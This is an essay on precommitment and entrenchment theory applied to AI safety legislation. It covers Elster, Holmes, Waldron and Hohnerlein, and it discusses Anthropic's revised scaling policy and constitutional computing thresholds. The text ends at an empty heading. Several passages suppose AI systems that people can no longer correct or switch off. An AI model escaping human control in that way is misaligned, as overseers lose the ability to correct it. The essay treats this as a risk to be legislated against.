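# Precommitment theory and AI safety legislation: when a majority binds itself and when it binds others

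## Self-binding and the ways a legislature can make a law hard to change

Precommitment, also called self-binding, means removing some of one's own later options, or making them harder to choose, to prevent a choice one expects to regret. For example, a drinker might hand the car keys to a friend before a party. Many political theorists explain constitutions the same way, saying that a people in a calm moment makes certain laws hard for itself to change because it expects temptation later. Critics reply that those who adopt a constitution and those who must live under it are mostly different people. The philosopher Christina Rothwell (2017), in *The Constitution of Theseus*, calls this complaint by its usual name, the "dead hand of the past".

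The same dispute now arises over artificial intelligence (AI). Some legislators and campaigners want safety rules that a later majority could not easily repeal. Others want to stop later legislatures, or lower ones, from making such rules at all. Either side can present its measure as foresight, but whether it is foresight about oneself or control over somebody else depends on how the measure works.

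### Ulysses and his crew

In book 12 of the *Odyssey*, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses that his ship will pass the Sirens, whose song drives sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live. He has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and ignore him if he orders them to let him go. When the Sirens sing, he begs and threatens, but the crew row on until the danger is past and then untie him.

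Any precommitment has the same parts as the story of Ulysses and the Sirens. An earlier Ulysses gives an order that a later Ulysses wants to reverse. The earlier one foresees the lapse in detail, because Circe has told him which song he will hear, where he will hear it, and what it will do to him. The rope is the device that holds him, but it works only if the crew, who are easy to forget, refuse his later order to untie him.

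In a passage that opens the constitutional chapter of Jon Elster's *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Spinoza compares Ulysses's crew to a king's judges. A prudent king tells his judges to apply the established law even against his own later commands, so judges who refuse such a command are obeying him. Philosophers now use the term "Ulysses contract" for an arrangement in which one person gets another to hold her to her earlier intentions and disregard her later change of mind. *Binding the Self* (2023) argues that the earlier will outranks the later one only where it better expresses values the person still holds at the later time. Krzysztof Pelc (2026), in an essay also titled *Ulysses Unbound*, asks how the crew can know which Ulysses to trust. In Spinoza's telling, Ulysses thanked the crew afterwards, which is about the best evidence they could have that they trusted the right one, but a legislature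 that binds its successors cannot count on being thanked.

### Elster's criteria

Most of this literature draws on *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the Norwegian social theorist Elster. Elster gave five criteria that any definition of self-binding would have to respect, but did not define it himself. Rothwell quotes the criteria with the reasons for them. Below, t1 is the time of binding and t2 is the time of temptation.

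1. To bind oneself is to carry out a decision at t1 in order to raise the probability of carrying out another decision at t2.
2. The act at t1 must take something away. If the options open at t2 include all those that would have been open without it, nobody has bound himself.
3. The act must set up some causal process in the external world.
4. The resistance to acting at t1 must be smaller than the resistance the person would have met at t2 without that act.
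5. The act must be one of commission, not of omission.

Suppose a smoker who wants to quit tells his friends so, in order to make himself less likely to smoke. This counts as binding himself partly because he intends that effect. Forgetting his lighter on a walk might also make him smoke less that day, but it wouldn't be self-binding. Once his friends know, he can still light a cigarette, but he has lost the option of doing so without risking their ridicule, which would come from outside his own head. Elster contrasts this with "decisions to decide", in which the smoker simply resolves to resist. Elster thought these had little effect because a weak will was the original problem. Telling friends over lunch is also easier than refusing a cigarette at midnight, and it is something the smoker does, unlike merely failing to buy a packet.

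That last requirement matters for law. Elster included it because a person's preference for staying in some state is no evidence that he would have chosen to enter it. Defenders of old constitutions sometimes argue that a generation that leaves a clause alone has tacitly agreed to it. By Elster's criteria, at least, a generation does not bind itself to a clause by leaving it alone.

### The default, and six departures from it

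In most democracies, a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by the same procedure and simple majority used to enact it. A parliament that adopts a licensing regime for AI developers by 51 votes to 49 cannot, by ordinary legislation, stop its successor from abolishing the regime by the same margin. An ordinary statute is therefore a weak precommitment. Repeal does take time and attention, and in the United States it requires both chambers of Congress and normally the president's signature. But these obstacles protect every statute, and a majority cannot raise them for the one law it cares about most.

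There is a good argument for the default, which is that each legislature draws its authority from its own voters and doesn't gain more by coming first. Rothwell describes a paradox that Elster saw here, that every generation would like to bind the next without being bound by the last. But Elster also thought that a democracy with no fixed points would be "incontinent, vacillating and inefficient", constantly reopening settled plans and leaving citizens unable to keep track of the rules. This is why entrenchment is attractive. Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than an ordinary statute, or trying to. The binding majority is the one that adopts such a rule, and the bound majority is the later one that must live with it.

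Legislatures and voters have several devices for this:

- A constitutional clause places the rule in the country's highest law. Courts can then set aside statutes that conflict with it, and only a formal amendment can remove it.
- A supermajority requirement raises the share of votes needed to change a rule above one half, often to two thirds. A minority of just over a third can then keep the rule in place.
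- A voter initiative lets citizens enact a law themselves at the ballot box. In some US states the legislature cannot then rewrite the law without going back to the voters, unless the measure itself permits it.
- An express-termination clause provides that a rule ends only if a later law says so in words. It guards against repeal by accident or implication, though US courts have doubted that one Congress can demand even this much of the next.
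- A release condition ends a restriction when a stated event occurs or a stated body makes a finding, for example that a class of AI systems is safe. If the event can never occur, the restriction is permanent in all but name.
- A ban on another level of government stops states or provinces from legislating on a subject. When US federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. A Senate draft described in CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* would have barred the states from passing AI statutes for ten years.

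Each device depends on someone to hold the legislature to it, and who that is varies. Judges protect a constitutional clause. A blocking minority of legislators protects a supermajority rule, and may do so for reasons unrelated to its original purpose. Voters protect an initiative. Under a release condition, the power lies with whoever decides whether the condition has been met, so the choice of decision-maker matters a great deal. The ban on another level of government fits the idea of self-binding worst, because a Congress that forbids the states to regulate AI restricts their options while keeping all of its own, including the option to lift the ban whenever it likes.

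### A promise with no outside holder

In a recent case from the AI industry, a company made a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in 2026, with no outside party to hold it to that promise. The case is simpler than a legislature's because the same body made the promise and withdrew it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy tied levels of AI capability to required safeguards. For example, if a model became able to help with making biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft in place. The company said the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). The policy also allowed exceptions, which *Anthropic's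 RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces through its versions. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. The second allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

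On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the whole scheme. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", referring to the recommendations. Some conditional promises to delay survive in an appendix. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model able to automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It also promises to delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards lag behind theirs. These clauses look much like release conditions, but Anthropic judges whether they apply, and its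 board can approve changes to the policy after consulting a trust that is part of the company's governance.

The policy's main reason is a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that the capability thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than expected, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone.

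Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, goes further in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He rejects the picture of a company "binding ourselves to the mast" and points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He also argues that binding commitments are harder to get right than he had thought, and that a wrong one makes it harder to do the right thing later. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered a pause or slowdown, and Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models had not crossed it, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls. The Ulysses story leaves out this problem, because Ulysses did not have to decide whether he was hearing the Sirens. When the people bound by a rule also decide when it applies, a stricter rule gives them a stronger motive to conclude that it does not.

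Critics were not persuaded. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter recalled more than a dozen occasions on which Anthropic employees had said that the policy did bind them to a mast. The commenter objected that nobody has committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Others wrote that people had relied on the pledge when making career decisions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word. By November, the signatories of an open letter, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, were accusing Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". "Weakened" is accurate, but "quietly" is unfair to the February change, which the company announced and explained the day it was made.

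Williams and Freund take a middle position. They think dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. But they also doubt that the company would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a commitment nobody would keep.

Anthropic seems to have learned that the thresholds were ambiguous by trying to apply them. But it foresaw pressure from rivals well enough to write an escape clause, and Karnofsky himself says that the poor prospects for regulation were not a recent discovery. A precommitment is supposed to hold against the pressures its maker foresaw. Anthropic's policy set up Elster's causal process in the outside world only weakly, through the prospect of embarrassment. That was still enough to get costly engineering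 done, since Karnofsky credits the old policy with a level of protection against misuse that Anthropic would not otherwise have reached. We cannot know whether embarrassment could have stopped a training run, because Anthropic withdrew the promise before its condition was met.

Anthropic has since held back by choice. In April it amended the policy to make clear that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit (Anthropic's version history, 2026). In November it delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). It has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Lisa Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). These are real sacrifices, but the company decided on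 them at the time and can end them by its own decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still opposes a general halt to AI development but now asks for legislation, including speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

A statute would subject the company to enforcement it does not control, but it would not bind the legislature in the same way, because the next majority could repeal it. Anyone who fears repeal will turn to one of the devices above. The comparison with Ulysses is weaker here, because the people who impose the constraint may not be the ones who later want to escape it. A majority that makes AI rules hard to undo may be binding later people who disagree, rather than itself. Elster came to doubt that constitutions are cases of self-binding. Rothwell (2025) replies in *Ulysses Rebound* that both sides have been wrong to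 assume that a real commitment must be one an agent imposes on itself.

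## The argument that constitutional limits make democracy possible

The American political theorist Stephen Holmes argued in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988) that some constitutional limits take nothing away from later majorities, because without those limits no majority could decide anything. He was answering the complaint that a democrat seems to have little reason to accept a constitution that mostly binds people who had no part in writing it. His argument works well for rules about voting but much less well for rules about policy, which include most AI legislation.

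### Jefferson and Paine against the dead

Holmes was answering a view that Thomas Jefferson and Thomas Paine had put forward two centuries earlier. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, Jefferson asked "whether one generation of men has a right to bind another", and remarked that nobody in Europe or America seemed to have raised the question. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the legal right to use a property and take its fruits without owning it. Jefferson reasoned that when people die, their share goes back to society and they keep no powers or rights over it.

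Jefferson then derived a time limit from the premises that a living generation can bind only itself and that, within a generation, the majority binds everyone. He calculated that more than half of the adults alive on any given day would be dead nineteen years later. Because the majority that made a law would no longer exist by then, he concluded that laws, constitutions and public debts should lapse after nineteen years. In modern terms, he was proposing that every law have a sunset clause, a provision that ends it on a set date unless the legislature renews it. He thought the power to repeal laws was not enough, because repealing a law involves obstacles that letting it expire does not.

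Paine made a similar case in *Rights of Man* (1791). His opponent, Edmund Burke, had relied on the English Parliament of 1689, which promised obedience to William and Mary on behalf of all future generations. Paine replied that no parliament had ever had the right to bind later generations, and that each generation must be as free as the ones before it. But he did not want laws to expire. He thought an old law still binds because the living could repeal it and have chosen not to. His objection therefore applies only to rules that the living cannot easily repeal, and not to ordinary statutes.

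### Madison's reply

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (February 1790), Madison divided public acts into constitutions, laws that a legislature cannot revoke at will (debts are his main example), and ordinary laws. He raised a different objection to Jefferson's argument for each.

Madison argued that a constitution that expired every nineteen years would lose the respect that comes with age. Factions would form around each renewal, and if a renewal failed, the country would have no government. On debts, he thought Jefferson was wrong in principle as well as in practice, because the living inherit improvements that the dead paid for. A generation that borrows to repel an invasion has spared its descendants a conquest, and may fairly leave them part of the debt, provided the burdens it passes on do not exceed the benefits. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so every expiry date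 would set off a struggle between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. Madison also replied that the obstacles Jefferson saw to repealing a law would make renewing one hard too, so a society could lose laws it badly needed.

Jefferson had assumed that a majority may bind a minority. Madison's last and most fundamental argument was that this right does not come from a law of nature. In his view, people agreed to majority rule because it was convenient, and they could have agreed to require a larger share. Before they agreed on anything, only a unanimous decision would have bound everybody. So if each generation must start without inherited rules, it must start without majority rule, and every young person who comes of age must either consent expressly or remain free of the law. Madison concluded that we have to infer consent from the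 absence of objection.

Madison's inference from silence to consent is weaker than he made it sound. If a constitution takes a two-thirds vote to amend, 60 percent of the legislature can object and still change nothing, so people may stay silent because objecting is useless. Still, Madison had found the weak point in Jefferson's case, which relied on the authority of majorities but rejected the inherited rule that gives majorities their authority.

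### How a rule can create a majority

Holmes opens his chapter with Rousseau's remark that it is absurd for the will to put itself in chains for the future. He then lists modern versions of this puzzle, such as why a minority of citizens should be able to block an amendment that the rest want. These questions all rest on the assumption that a limit on power can only reduce it.

Holmes rejected that assumption by drawing on Jean Bodin, a sixteenth-century French absolutist. According to St. John's review of *Passions and Constraint*, Holmes's 1995 book on these ideas, Bodin advised the king to stop trying to save souls and punish heretics. Such efforts failed, and they provoked rebellions that made the king lose his authority elsewhere. A king who accepted the limit would end up with more power. Holmes called this way of thinking "positive constitutionalism", as opposed to the "negative" view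 that constitutions exist mainly to protect liberty by hampering the government.

He then applied Bodin's lesson to the people. Unlike a crowd, a king has a will before any law governs how he uses it. Kis explains in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009) that individuals cannot act as a body until they agree on a procedure for making decisions, and that they cannot decide anything else while the procedure itself is always in dispute.

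Until a legislature has a rule for counting votes, there is no fact about what its majority wants, as an example with invented numbers shows. Nine legislators must choose between strict licensing of AI models, light licensing and no licensing. Four of them rank the options strict, light, none. Three rank them none, light, strict. The other two prefer light licensing, then none, then strict. If each casts one vote and the option with the most votes wins, strict licensing wins with four. If the top two options go to a runoff, the two supporters of light licensing switch to no licensing, which wins by five to four. If the legislators vote on each pair of options, light licensing beats strict by five to four and none by six to three. Each procedure produces a different winner from the same rankings.

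Philosophers call a rule constitutive if it makes an activity possible, and regulative if it limits an activity that already exists. A speed limit is regulative, because people can drive fast whether or not there is one. The rules of chess are constitutive, because without them people could move pieces around a board but nobody could give checkmate. Similarly, a raised hand is a vote only under a rule that makes it one. Holmes's argument also covers free speech and the powers of office, because voters cannot choose between parties if the government may silence one of them, and their choice has no effect unless somebody holds an office with the power to carry it out. Even Jeremy Waldron, Holmes's main critic, accepts part of this. In a chapter excerpted as *Waldron on Democracy*, he distinguishes rights that make up the democratic process from rights that are conditions of its legitimacy.

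The argument also helps answer a question Levinson (2011) raises in *Parchment and Politics*, which is what corresponds to the ropes when a constitution is compared with Ulysses. For voting rules at least, part of the answer may be that politicians need the rules. A party that wants its victories accepted has a reason to accept defeat. Opponents of a rule on carbon emissions or computer chips have no such reason to respect it.

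Holmes went further and argued that a constitution's framers should make its procedures hard to revise, because later generations need procedures in order to cooperate. He concluded that constitutional limits and democracy present "a paradox, not a contradiction". St. John thinks Holmes overstated the case by denying any necessary tension between the two. That seems right, because a rule can create a majority's power and also stop that majority from doing what it wants.

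### Capacity, stability and passion

People who defend constitutions in Holmes's way often run together three claims, which justify quite different things.

One argument is that rules create the people's capacity to act. This justifies having some procedure, but not a particular one, and it gives no reason to make the procedure hard to change, since a parliament that could amend its electoral statute tomorrow still has an electoral law today. Waldron concludes that Holmes has described "procedural pre-decision" rather than precommitment, because settling how to decide does not rule out any particular decision. Kis replies that procedures differ in how often they lead to good decisions, so people who adopt a better one deliberately rule out some of the worse results. This gives them a reason to protect a good procedure, but only if they can agree on what a good result would be.

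Another claim is that rules save later generations from having to reopen every question, which was Elster's worry about a democracy with no fixed points. That worry justifies making change somewhat harder, such as by requiring a waiting period or a second vote. How much harder depends on how often people would otherwise reopen the question. The claim also isn't specific to procedural rules, since permanently settling a tax rate or a border would save time too.

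The last claim is that rules guard against passion, and it is the only one of the three that resembles the story of Ulysses. Rothwell quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek, who described a constitution as Peter Sober binding Peter Drunk. If true, the claim could justify limits on the content of laws as well as on how legislators make them, so its scope is much wider than that of the other two. But anyone who makes it needs evidence that the later majority will act from passion, when it might only disagree with the earlier one. They also have to explain why a delay would not be enough to let a panic pass.

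Holmes did not need the claim about passion, since on Kis's reading he thought a people would have good reason to bind even perfectly rational successors. That makes his argument stronger but narrower. Someone who cites Holmes to support a hard-to-change policy is probably relying on the Peter Drunk argument without mentioning it.

### Which rules deserve entrenchment

In *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments* (2024), the legal scholar Jakob Hohnerlein asks how far such arguments reach. He values simple majority rule because it lets a minority change the law if it later becomes the majority. Any exception needs its own justification, and he thinks the way a constitution came about cannot provide one. A broad consensus at the founding may fade, and then it is unclear why a rule should survive when only a minority still wants it. He therefore looks at the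 rule's content, and considers entrenchment legitimate where the rule helps ensure that laws made by a majority can be justified to everyone who must obey them.

Rules that protect the democratic process are the easiest to justify. Free elections, free speech, peaceful assembly and an equal chance for the opposition cannot depend on the goodwill of the current majority, because a majority that abolished them would take away the minority's chance to replace it. Individual rights can also be justified if they protect people's ability to run their own lives. For Hohnerlein, the state may restrict such rights, but it must show that the restriction serves an important aim and goes no further than necessary.

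Hohnerlein accepts only part of Holmes's argument, even on procedure. He points out that an electoral system has to be in place before anyone can vote, but that it works even when a simple majority can amend it. Politicians in most democracies do not demand a new voting system every time they lose a vote on taxes, so they do not need a constitution to stop them. He would entrench the core of democracy and leave most of the detail to ordinary law.

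Chile shows why the detail matters. Under the Pinochet dictatorship's constitution, as amended during the transition to democracy, each constituency elected two members, and the leading list won both seats only if it got twice as many votes as the runner-up. In a contest between two lists, a little over a third of the vote was therefore enough for half the seats. Changing the voting system required four sevenths of both chambers, which gave the right, its main beneficiary, a veto. The system lasted from 1989 until 2015. These procedural rules created a legislature that could act, as Holmes's argument requires, but they also helped the losing side block reforms that large majorities of voters supported. Hohnerlein hesitates to call the voting system unfair in itself, given what other democracies use, but objects that a dictatorship imposed it and that the constitution then protected it from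 ordinary reform.

This argument gives less support to entrenching cultural traditions. Ireland's 1937 constitution prohibited divorce and required the state to punish blasphemy, and a 1983 amendment protected the life of the unborn. The constitution is comparatively easy to amend, since an amendment needs only a simple majority in each house and in a referendum, and the Irish have since removed or loosened all of these provisions. They handed the questions of divorce and abortion to the legislature. Hohnerlein reads this as a sign that some questions do not belong in a constitution. He objects partly because the original text left some people out, and writing one group's way of life into the highest law implies that everybody else matters less.

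He is equally critical of entrenched economic policy, such as a duty to balance the budget. Economists disagree about which policies bring prosperity, and even if they agreed, voters would have to weigh prosperity against welfare and the environment. Entrenching one theory so that a majority cannot overturn it treats the common good as something for experts to discover.

The weakest part of this account is the line between principle and policy, which Hohnerlein admits is not always easy to draw. He relies a good deal on the idea that reasonable people do not dispute the core of democracy and individual dignity. Libertarians would put property rights in that core, while he leaves most regulation of commercial property to legislatures. The account still gives a usable test, which is whether a later majority needs the rule in order to govern or the people who wrote it just think it is wise.

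### Voting rights and computing thresholds

Neither Holmes nor Hohnerlein discusses AI, so this section extends their reasoning to it. The first case is a constitutional clause under which only human citizens may vote in elections, sit in the legislature and vote bills into law. Officials could use AI systems to draft bills or summarise evidence, but no system could make the final decision.

This clause fits Holmes's argument well, because it settles who belongs to the majority. Kis, quoting the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, says that in a self-governing community the citizens must "rule their officials, in the final analysis, rather than vice versa". If a parliament irrevocably gave an AI system the last word on the national budget, elections would continue, but winning one would no longer give anybody power over public money. Today's minority could later become the majority and still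 have no say in the budget. A clause that prevents this leaves the later majority with more power than it would otherwise have had.

Even so, the claim about capacity cannot by itself exclude an assembly of ninety people and ten AI systems, which would also have a settled procedure and could pass laws. Excluding it requires a further premise, that the people who live under the laws should make them. Few would dispute that now, but a later generation might come to believe that some AI systems are members of the community and not just its tools, so it would be a mistake to put even this clause beyond amendment. Hohnerlein's warning about detail also applies. A constitution can require that humans decide and let ordinary law settle whether a machine may count the ballots.

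Now suppose that the same constitution required a licence for any AI model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation used in training is a rough guide to how capable a model is, and so to how dangerous it might be. A legislature may have good reasons to pass such a law, but putting it in the constitution gives later majorities no power they would otherwise lack. Without the clause, they could still vote, debate, fill offices and legislate, and they could pass a licensing law themselves.

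Holmes's argument requires a rule that creates the majority's own power to decide, and a licensing threshold doesn't do that. The clause is constitutive in the sense that nothing can be a licensed model without a licensing rule, but almost any law creates some new status, as taxi licensing does.

The wish to avoid reopening old questions supports putting the threshold in the constitution only a little. A fixed number helps developers plan, but an ordinary statute already gives them a fair amount of stability. The number will also become outdated. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of less computation, so a threshold that catches the dangerous models one year may miss them a few years later. Rothwell observes that a constitution which tries to specify every application quickly becomes obsolete if it cannot keep up with technology. If a correction took a two-thirds vote,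 a minority could block it, even when a more cautious majority wanted to lower the threshold. A hard-to-change rule would therefore constrain a careful successor as well as the reckless one that supporters of strict regulation tend to have in mind. They could avoid this by writing the threshold as a minimum and letting ordinary statutes go further, but the constitution would still contain a number that people might no longer believe in.

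Under Hohnerlein's classification, the threshold, like a balanced-budget requirement, is a contested judgment about good policy. He is more favorable to clauses that set a goal and let the legislature choose the means. Constitutional duties to protect the environment, for instance, can oblige a legislature to have some policy and to base it on adequate information. A similar AI clause might require the legislature to maintain a system for controlling dangerous models and to review its thresholds every few years.

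### Mistakes that nobody can reverse

A better argument for an entrenched threshold is that some policy mistakes take away later majorities' power to choose. If a company trains a system that people can no longer correct or switch off, the next majority may still have a parliament and elections but be unable to decide anything important. A rule that prevents this would protect self-government much as the right to vote does, even though it looks like technology policy.

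Hohnerlein supplies a principle for this, although he developed it for public debt. Defenders of balanced-budget rules say that deficits deprive future voters of choices. He answers that every policy changes what later governments can do, so democracy cannot require us to hand on any particular set of options. It does forbid decisions that would leave future policy-makers without any opportunity to carry out their own ideas. An ordinary deficit does not do that, but one that risks financial collapse might. He cites the German Constitutional Court, which reasoned similarly about financial guarantees for foreign states. It held that the principle of democracy rules out only extreme risks that could undermine the budget autonomy of future parliaments.

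Jefferson's premise supports the same conclusion. Someone who holds land in usufruct may take the harvest but may not ruin the field. If the living hold the earth on those terms, they have no right to destroy their successors' choices, just as the dead had no right to dictate to them. Despite his objections, Madison wrote that he would be glad to see Congress adopt the principle as a "salutary curb on the living generation", to stop it from imposing unjust burdens on the next.

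However, the argument from irreversible loss depends on three substantial assumptions. The loss must be close to total as well as permanent. AI that destroys jobs or concentrates wealth would leave later majorities with fewer good options, but so does a large deficit, and Hohnerlein would leave both to ordinary politics. The threshold must also identify the dangerous models, since a clause that covers the wrong ones does not protect anyone's choices. Finally, the clause must be able to prevent the loss, which is doubtful if developers in other countries can train the same systems without a licence.

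The argument also requires that an ordinary statute would not be enough. If a later majority would repeal the threshold only after learning that the models were safe, entrenchment would only delay the repeal. Supporters of entrenchment therefore have to believe that some majority would repeal an ordinary statute while the danger is still real, whether from excitement, commercial pressure or fear of a foreign rival. This belief reintroduces the claim about passion, or something close to it, into an argument that was supposed to be about protecting choice.

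In its favour, the two possible errors are unequal. If the threshold is too strict, people lose some years of benefits, which may include medicines that would have saved lives, but they can still amend the constitution. If they repeal a threshold that was needed, they may not get a chance to correct the mistake. For anyone who thinks the risk substantial, that is a strong reason to make repeal difficult. It is a better reason for a general ban on creating systems beyond human control, similar to the German court's ban on extreme financial risks, than for a threshold set at a fixed number of operations. But someone must decide which systems a general ban covers. If a court or an agency decides, a later majority that thinks a system is safe must accept the judgment of people it did not choose, on a question on which well-informed people disagree.

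## The objection that one group binds another

The best-known attack on the comparison with Ulysses also starts from disagreement among well-informed people. In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, Waldron (1998) argued that a people with a hard-to-change constitution resembles a divided group, in which the side that won first has locked out the side that may win later, more than it resembles a sailor who has himself tied to a mast. He reprinted the essay in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), and ten years later Kis reported that most people in the field seemed to think it had settled the matter.

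### Ulysses, the drinker and Bridget

When Ulysses begs the crew to untie him, he has learned nothing new about the Sirens, and once the ship is out of earshot he will agree with his earlier decision to be tied up. Waldron accepts this as a real precommitment, and says the same of the drinker who gives a friend his car keys before a party. Both cases have what Kis calls a cognitive asymmetry, in which the person thinks clearly when he makes the arrangement and expects to think badly later.

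Waldron then describes Bridget, who is torn between different views of religion. One day she settles firmly on a fundamentalist faith. She locks up the theological books that used to feed her doubts, gives the keys to a friend, and tells the friend never to return them, even if Bridget asks. Some months later the doubts come back and she asks for the keys. Her judgment is unimpaired, and she has begun to think that the other side may have been right. A friend who refuses her is taking sides in an argument that Bridget is having with herself, and nothing about her state of mind shows which side is correct.

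Waldron thinks citizens who argue about rights are in Bridget's position. Suppose 70 percent of a parliament votes to ban a class of AI systems and to require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban. Twenty years later, 60 percent want to lift it, but that is short of two-thirds, so the ban stays. People held both opinions at both times, and only the number holding each has changed. Waldron sees no reason to treat the first split as the people's real view and the second as a fit of madness.

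He does not deny that whole countries sometimes panic, but thinks a delay would be enough to handle that. He also thinks it presumptuous to assume that later majorities will want to crush minorities, and describes the attitude behind an entrenched bill of rights as "self-assurance combined with mistrust". He calls anyone who sees Ulysses in all this an idiot. The legal philosopher Wil Waluchow replied in a 2005 article subtitled *An Idiot Defends*, where he finds "considerable truth in the Ulysses metaphor" despite deep disagreement about what Canada's Charter of Rights requires in particular cases.

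Waldron's objection does not show that every later majority resembles Bridget. Legislators who repeal a safety rule because a company has threatened to leave the country may regret it within a year, as the drinker would. But others may vote for the same repeal because they have read the evidence and changed their minds, and an entrenched rule stops both groups.

### Judges compared with ropes

Waldron's other objection concerns the judgment required of whoever holds the keys. A rope restrains Ulysses mechanically, but even the drinker's friend has to do some interpreting. In a passage that Rothwell quotes, the arrangement "operates via the friend's judgment and decision". If the drinker's baby falls ill during the party and everyone else is drunk or has no licence, the friend must decide whether the instruction still applies.

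Judges who apply a constitution have far more to decide. *Disagreement and an Australian Bill of Rights* (2002), a review essay on Waldron's book, explains that bills of rights use general language because people disagree about particular cases. The courts then have to settle those cases. A people that hands such a question to judges is therefore submitting to the judges' opinion, because it never gave an answer of its own for them to enforce. Under a general ban on AI systems beyond human control, for example, a court would have to decide whether people control a system that they can switch off only by ruining their own economy.

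Rothwell answers that giving up control is the whole point of handing over the keys. That is a fair answer for the drinker, since most friends would refuse to return the keys, as he asked them to. The answer is weaker when the instruction did not settle the hard question.

Another answer is that judges are good at moral reasoning. The legal philosopher Michael Moore argued that they meet moral questions in concrete detail every day, and that job security frees them from political expediency. Waldron replied that people also disagree about who reasons well. Some trust people with a stake in the outcome, some trust scholars, and some think scholars muddle things. He thinks moralists have nothing comparable to the shared method that scientists accept independently of their particular disputes.

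Waldron's contrast with science matters for AI because a single rule can involve both kinds of question. Testers can use shared methods to investigate whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, so a legislature that leaves that question to a technical body gives up less authority than he feared. But expertise in testing does not determine how much risk the public should accept in exchange for new medicines.

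Some critics think Waldron exaggerates what courts can do. The legal scholar William Eskridge argued that the US Supreme Court cannot prevail against popular outrage and mostly slows down rash legislation. The review essay points out that a court too weak to frustrate a majority is also less able to protect anyone from one.

Waldron would rather leave the decision to an elected legislature. If the legislature gets it wrong, citizens can tell themselves that "at least they made their own mistake about democracy". This is less comforting when the mistake is irreversible, because many of the people who must live with it had no part in making it.

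### Elster's retreat

In 1979 Elster briefly suggested that regular elections might be the electorate's way of protecting itself against its impulsiveness. He retracted this in *Ulysses Unbound*, writing, "Obviously, no electorate ever did anything of the kind." He now thought he had underestimated how much a society differs from a person.

A person can also be divided, as when he wants to dye his hair green tonight but knows he will regret it. The part of him that plans for the long term has some claim to be in charge, but no group in a society has an inherent claim to speak for the general interest. Society, as Elster put it, has "neither an ego nor an id". When a majority presents itself as the far-sighted part of the nation, its opponents can say the same of themselves. Supporters of strict AI rules may see a public dazzled by new products, while supporters of loose rules may see one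 frightened by films.

Elster also reports the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Taken literally, this is too strong. In 1997 Britain's new Labour government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates within days of taking office, and then governed for thirteen years without that power. But Seip's suspicion is reasonable when a government expects to lose the next election, because it then gives up very little by entrenching its policies.

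The other difference between individuals and societies is enforcement. A person can have somebody else hold him to a commitment, but a society has nobody outside it to do this, apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, which can only make a commitment harder to break. The framers of a constitution also have to allow some way of amending it, or it might one day force the country into disaster. A majority can then use that procedure during the very lapse the framers feared. Elster therefore worried that a constitution may not bind anybody, in addition to his concern that it may bind people other than its framers.

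Some defend the comparison by treating a people as a single agent that lives through many generations. On this view Canadians bound themselves, although no Canadian now alive took part. Ronald Dworkin compared citizens to members of a team, who share in its victories and defeats even if their own contribution made no difference. Waldron thought this kind of argument strained the ideas of self and agency that precommitment depends on. The team comparison also fails to show that one generation may bind the next, since players can share in last season's defeat without last season's captain having the right to choose this season's tactics.

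### Which Ulysses the crew should trust

In a November 2025 lecture, Pelc asked which Ulysses to trust. Bridget's case makes that question harder to answer. Her first instruction also came earlier, so the crew cannot trust the earlier Ulysses just because he came first.

In Homer the crew have better evidence than that. The warning came from Circe, who had nothing to gain from it, and she described the bones of the Sirens' previous victims. Ulysses also told the crew in advance that he would beg and ordered them to tie him tighter when he did, so his begging confirms what he predicted.

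A court or a blocking minority rarely has evidence of this kind. Legislators who pass an AI law may correctly predict that a later parliament will want to repeal it, but that does not show a lapse in judgment, because a parliament that had learned the law was unnecessary would want to repeal it too. They would have to predict something more specific, such as a repeal that follows a rival country's announcement and comes without new evidence about safety. Even then, legislators who benefit from the law have a motive to treat any opposition to it as a lapse in judgment.

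### How deep disagreement can go

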